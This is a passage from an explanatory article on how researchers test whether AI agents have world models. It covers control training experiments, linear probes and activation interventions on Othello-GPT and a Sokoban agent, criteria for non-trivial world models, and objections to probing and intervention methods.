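| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched observations made the agent's predictions much worse but still produced 89 percent of the improvement in single-attempt success, so the first two rows alone don't show that better predictions caused the improvement. Without the list of commands, the agent trained on correct observations did the worst of the three, solving 53 percent of tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 71 percent after mismatched training and 74 percent after random rewards. In ScienceWorld, a text environment for science experiments, 72 percent of the agent's predictions were right after training on correct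 observations and 10 percent after mismatched training, but single-attempt success was below 2 percent for both.

The agents had improved in other ways. On ALFWorld with the list, the untrained model failed to carry out an action on 63 percent of its steps and spent 25 percent of its steps in loops. After any of the three kinds of training, failures fell to at most 20 percent of steps and loops to at most 4 percent. The trained agents also compared possible actions more often before choosing one.

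These results don't show that the agents succeeded without a world model. The agent with random rewards predicted almost as well as the one trained on correct observations, so it may have had a usable model. And mismatched training rewarded an agent for stating wrong predictions, which could change what it states without changing what guides its actions. In one run, an agent trained this way and told to heat an apple reasoned that the microwave wouldn't work because there was no apple inside, then tried the microwave anyway and succeeded. The experiment shows that improving the agent's stated predictions was unnecessary for most of the gain, but researchers would need other evidence to find out what the agent knew.

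### Reading a network's activations

One place to look is inside the network. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the delivery robot's network keeps track of its floor. She records the network's activations at many moments, together with the true floor, and trains a probe to predict the floor from the activations. The simplest probe is linear:

$$\hat m = w \cdot z + b,$$

where $z$ is the list of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns. If the probe works on moments that it didn't see in training, the activations contain information about the floor.

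The network may not use this information, so the researcher can intervene. To make the probe read a different floor, $m'$, she changes the activations to

$$z' = z + \frac{m' - \hat m}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and lets the network continue from there. If the robot now behaves as it would on the other floor, the information affects its choices.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the best-known use of both methods, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from random legal games of Othello. They did not give it the board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. A two-layer probe misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with 26 percent for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights.

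They next changed the activations so that the probe's output showed one disk flipped to the other color. Flipping a disk usually changes which moves are legal, so the network's predictions should change too. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the predictions averaged about 2.7 errors without the intervention and about 0.1 with it. The intervention worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, so memorized training games alone could not explain the network's predictions.

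### Plans inside an agent with no built-in model

Probes of Othello-GPT recover the current board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for information about the future in an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent uses a recurrent network, which passes its activations from one step to the next and updates them several times before each move. Its designers gave it no transition model or search procedure.

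For every square of the puzzle, the researchers trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. The probes could predict both from the network's activations, and together these predictions formed a plan for the rest of the puzzle. When the researchers made the agent wait before its first move, the plan became more accurate, which suggests that the network was using the time to improve it.

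The researchers then altered the activations to describe a different plan, such as a longer path to a box when a shorter one was available. The agent usually followed the new plan. The agent's own plans grew in a way that resembled a search working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. These plans appeared in training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra time to compute.

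The agent's plans depend on predictions about where its pushes will move the boxes. But the probes decode only the predicted results of actions the agent expects to take, so we can't tell from them whether the network could predict the result of a push it would never consider, as a full one-step model could.

### Conditions against trivial cases

A probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) set out criteria for excluding them. They divide the network at some layer. The first part, $f_1$, turns the input $x$ into activations $z$, and the second part, $f_2$, turns the activations into an output. The input is itself an observation of the world, $x = \alpha(s)$, where $s$ is the state of the world. The activations contain a world model, in the sense of a representation of the current state,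 if

$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(s))\big) = \varphi(s),$$

where $\varphi$ picks out some feature of the world and $g$ is the probe. In practice, the two sides need to be only approximately equal.

Both $g$ and $\varphi$ must come from a class of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance, because a sufficiently complicated function could extract almost anything. Three further conditions rule out other trivial cases:

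| Condition | Requirement | How a robot that represents its floor could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | An equally simple function of the input doesn't already give the feature | A lamp at a fixed spot in its camera image shows the floor |
| Emergent | An equally simple function of the output doesn't give the feature | Its task is to announce the floor |
| Causal | The feature determines some aspect of the output that varies | It stores the floor but never uses it |

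The first of these conditions is stricter than it looks. Researchers have found linear representations of geography in language models, for example, but simple counts of which words occur together already contain rough linear information about places. Li and colleagues therefore want more evidence before calling such a representation learned. They also cite a theorem by Floris Takens. If a system has $n$ hidden quantities and an observer records one number from it at each moment, then under mild conditions $2n+1$ successive readings are enough to reconstruct the system's state. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and speed, so a network that receives five successive readings may appear to have discovered that state when its input already contained an equivalent description.

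A network can partly satisfy the causal condition. Li and colleagues cite a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing that neuron at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made the text negative. The neuron affects the tone of the output but doesn't determine which character comes next. A world model is "causally complete" only if it determines the whole output, which Li and colleagues consider unlikely outside simple artificial tasks.

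Othello-GPT does well by these standards. The board is not a simple function of the list of moves, because one move can flip many disks, and the probe did much worse on a random network. The legal moves don't determine the board, since different boards can allow the same moves. The interventions meet the causal condition. But Li and colleagues note that later studies found that the network also relies on various brittle heuristics. A network can have a world model that explains only part of what it does, or that it uses only in certain contexts. They suspect that researchers will find at most such limited world models in general-purpose systems.

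### Does the probe find the structure or supply it?

Suppose a door is unlocked when exactly one of two switches is on, and a robot's activations record only the positions of the switches. A linear probe for "unlocked" can classify at most three of the four switch combinations correctly. A two-layer probe can classify all four, but only because the probe learned the rule in its own training. A researcher who used it might wrongly conclude that the robot represents whether the door is unlocked.

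Something similar happened with Othello-GPT. Linear probes for whether a disk was black or white had done badly, so the original study used two-layer probes. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe works very well if it reads whether a disk belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disk is black if it belongs to the current player and black is about to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is about to move. This rule has the same form as the one for the door, and the two-layer probe had been computing it. The network did represent the board, but in terms of current player and opponent rather than black and white.

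So the objection was partly right about the original probe, and results from a simpler probe answered it. Comparisons with random networks also help, because a probe that computes the feature itself should do almost as well on a random network's activations. Interventions are a further check, because if the feature existed only in the probe, changing the activations to alter the probe's reading would be unlikely to change the network's output in exactly the way the new reading predicts.

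### Researchers find only what they look for

The Othello case also illustrates a second objection, that a probe can find only features that someone thought to look for. If the researchers had tried only linear probes for black and white, they might have concluded that the network had no model of the board. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing, much as the ball's absence from decoded MuZero images was weak evidence that the agent had lost track of it.

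An intervention can fail for similar reasons. Li and colleagues point out that a transformer may read and write the same information at several layers. If a researcher changes it at only one layer, later layers may restore the original value, so the change has no visible effect even though the network uses the information.

A tester has to choose what to ask about, whether by offering bets or by probing the network. A competent agent has to answer a bet somehow, but its network need not store the answer in a form that a simple probe can read.

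### Are intervention tests circular?

Richens and colleagues raise a third objection, that some intervention tests are circular. Suppose a researcher changes the delivery robot's activations so that a probe reads "landing" instead of "hall", and the robot steps toward the office instead of heading for the elevator. She concludes that the robot has a model of the building, because a robot that represented its location as the landing would plan to go that way. But her reasoning assumes that the robot uses a model to plan, which is what she set out to show. A robot that stored only the rules "in the hall, take the elevator" and "on the landing, go to the office" would react the same way.

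The test shows that the robot represents its location and that this representation affects its choice. That is enough for a world model in Li and colleagues' sense, but it doesn't show that the robot can predict the results of its actions. So whether the test is circular depends on whether the researcher claims that the robot has a world model in that sense or that it can make such predictions.

The objection is weaker when the correct response doesn't depend on a theory of how the agent thinks. In Othello, the rules determine which moves are legal on the altered board. Changing the network's representation of one disk can make some moves legal and others illegal, and the network has to get all of these changes right, including on impossible boards. Getting them right is hard to explain unless the network derives legal moves from something like the board. It could still do so with a collection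 of local rules about neighboring disks, without simulating any moves.

Bush and colleagues' interventions come closer to testing prediction, because they alter information about future actions and their results. A further experiment would be needed to show that the agent can predict the results of actions it doesn't intend to take. Researchers could hold the state fixed, change only the action the network is evaluating, and check whether the activations then encode the correct next state, even for actions the agent wouldn't choose. This is easy in MuZero, because its dynamics function takes any action as an input. In a network without such a module, researchers would first have to find where it evaluates actions, if it does.

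### What each kind of evidence can settle

Failure on a task shows that the agent, as the tester set it up, can't do that task reliably. To find the cause, the tester has to change one part of the system and keep the rest fixed. If the agent succeeds when given an exact simulator, its own predictions were probably inadequate, or it wasn't using them. If the simulator doesn't help, something else is wrong, though the agent's own model may be bad too. Qian and colleagues' agents therefore needed more than accurate predictions, but their failures don't show whether they could make such predictions themselves. The ARC-AGI-3 comparison is more conclusive. The same model succeeded once it could keep its reasoning, so its earlier failure can't have come from an inability to learn the games.

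When training improves an agent, comparing the result with training on wrong or random targets can show whether the correct content mattered. A probe can show that the agent's internals contain information about the current state, and an intervention can show that the agent uses it. A negative result from either method is not good evidence that the information is absent, because it may be in a form that nobody has looked for.

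Evidence about the one-step predictor is harder to get from internals. We can recover transition probabilities from a competent agent's choices between bets, but those choices don't show where the network stores this information.
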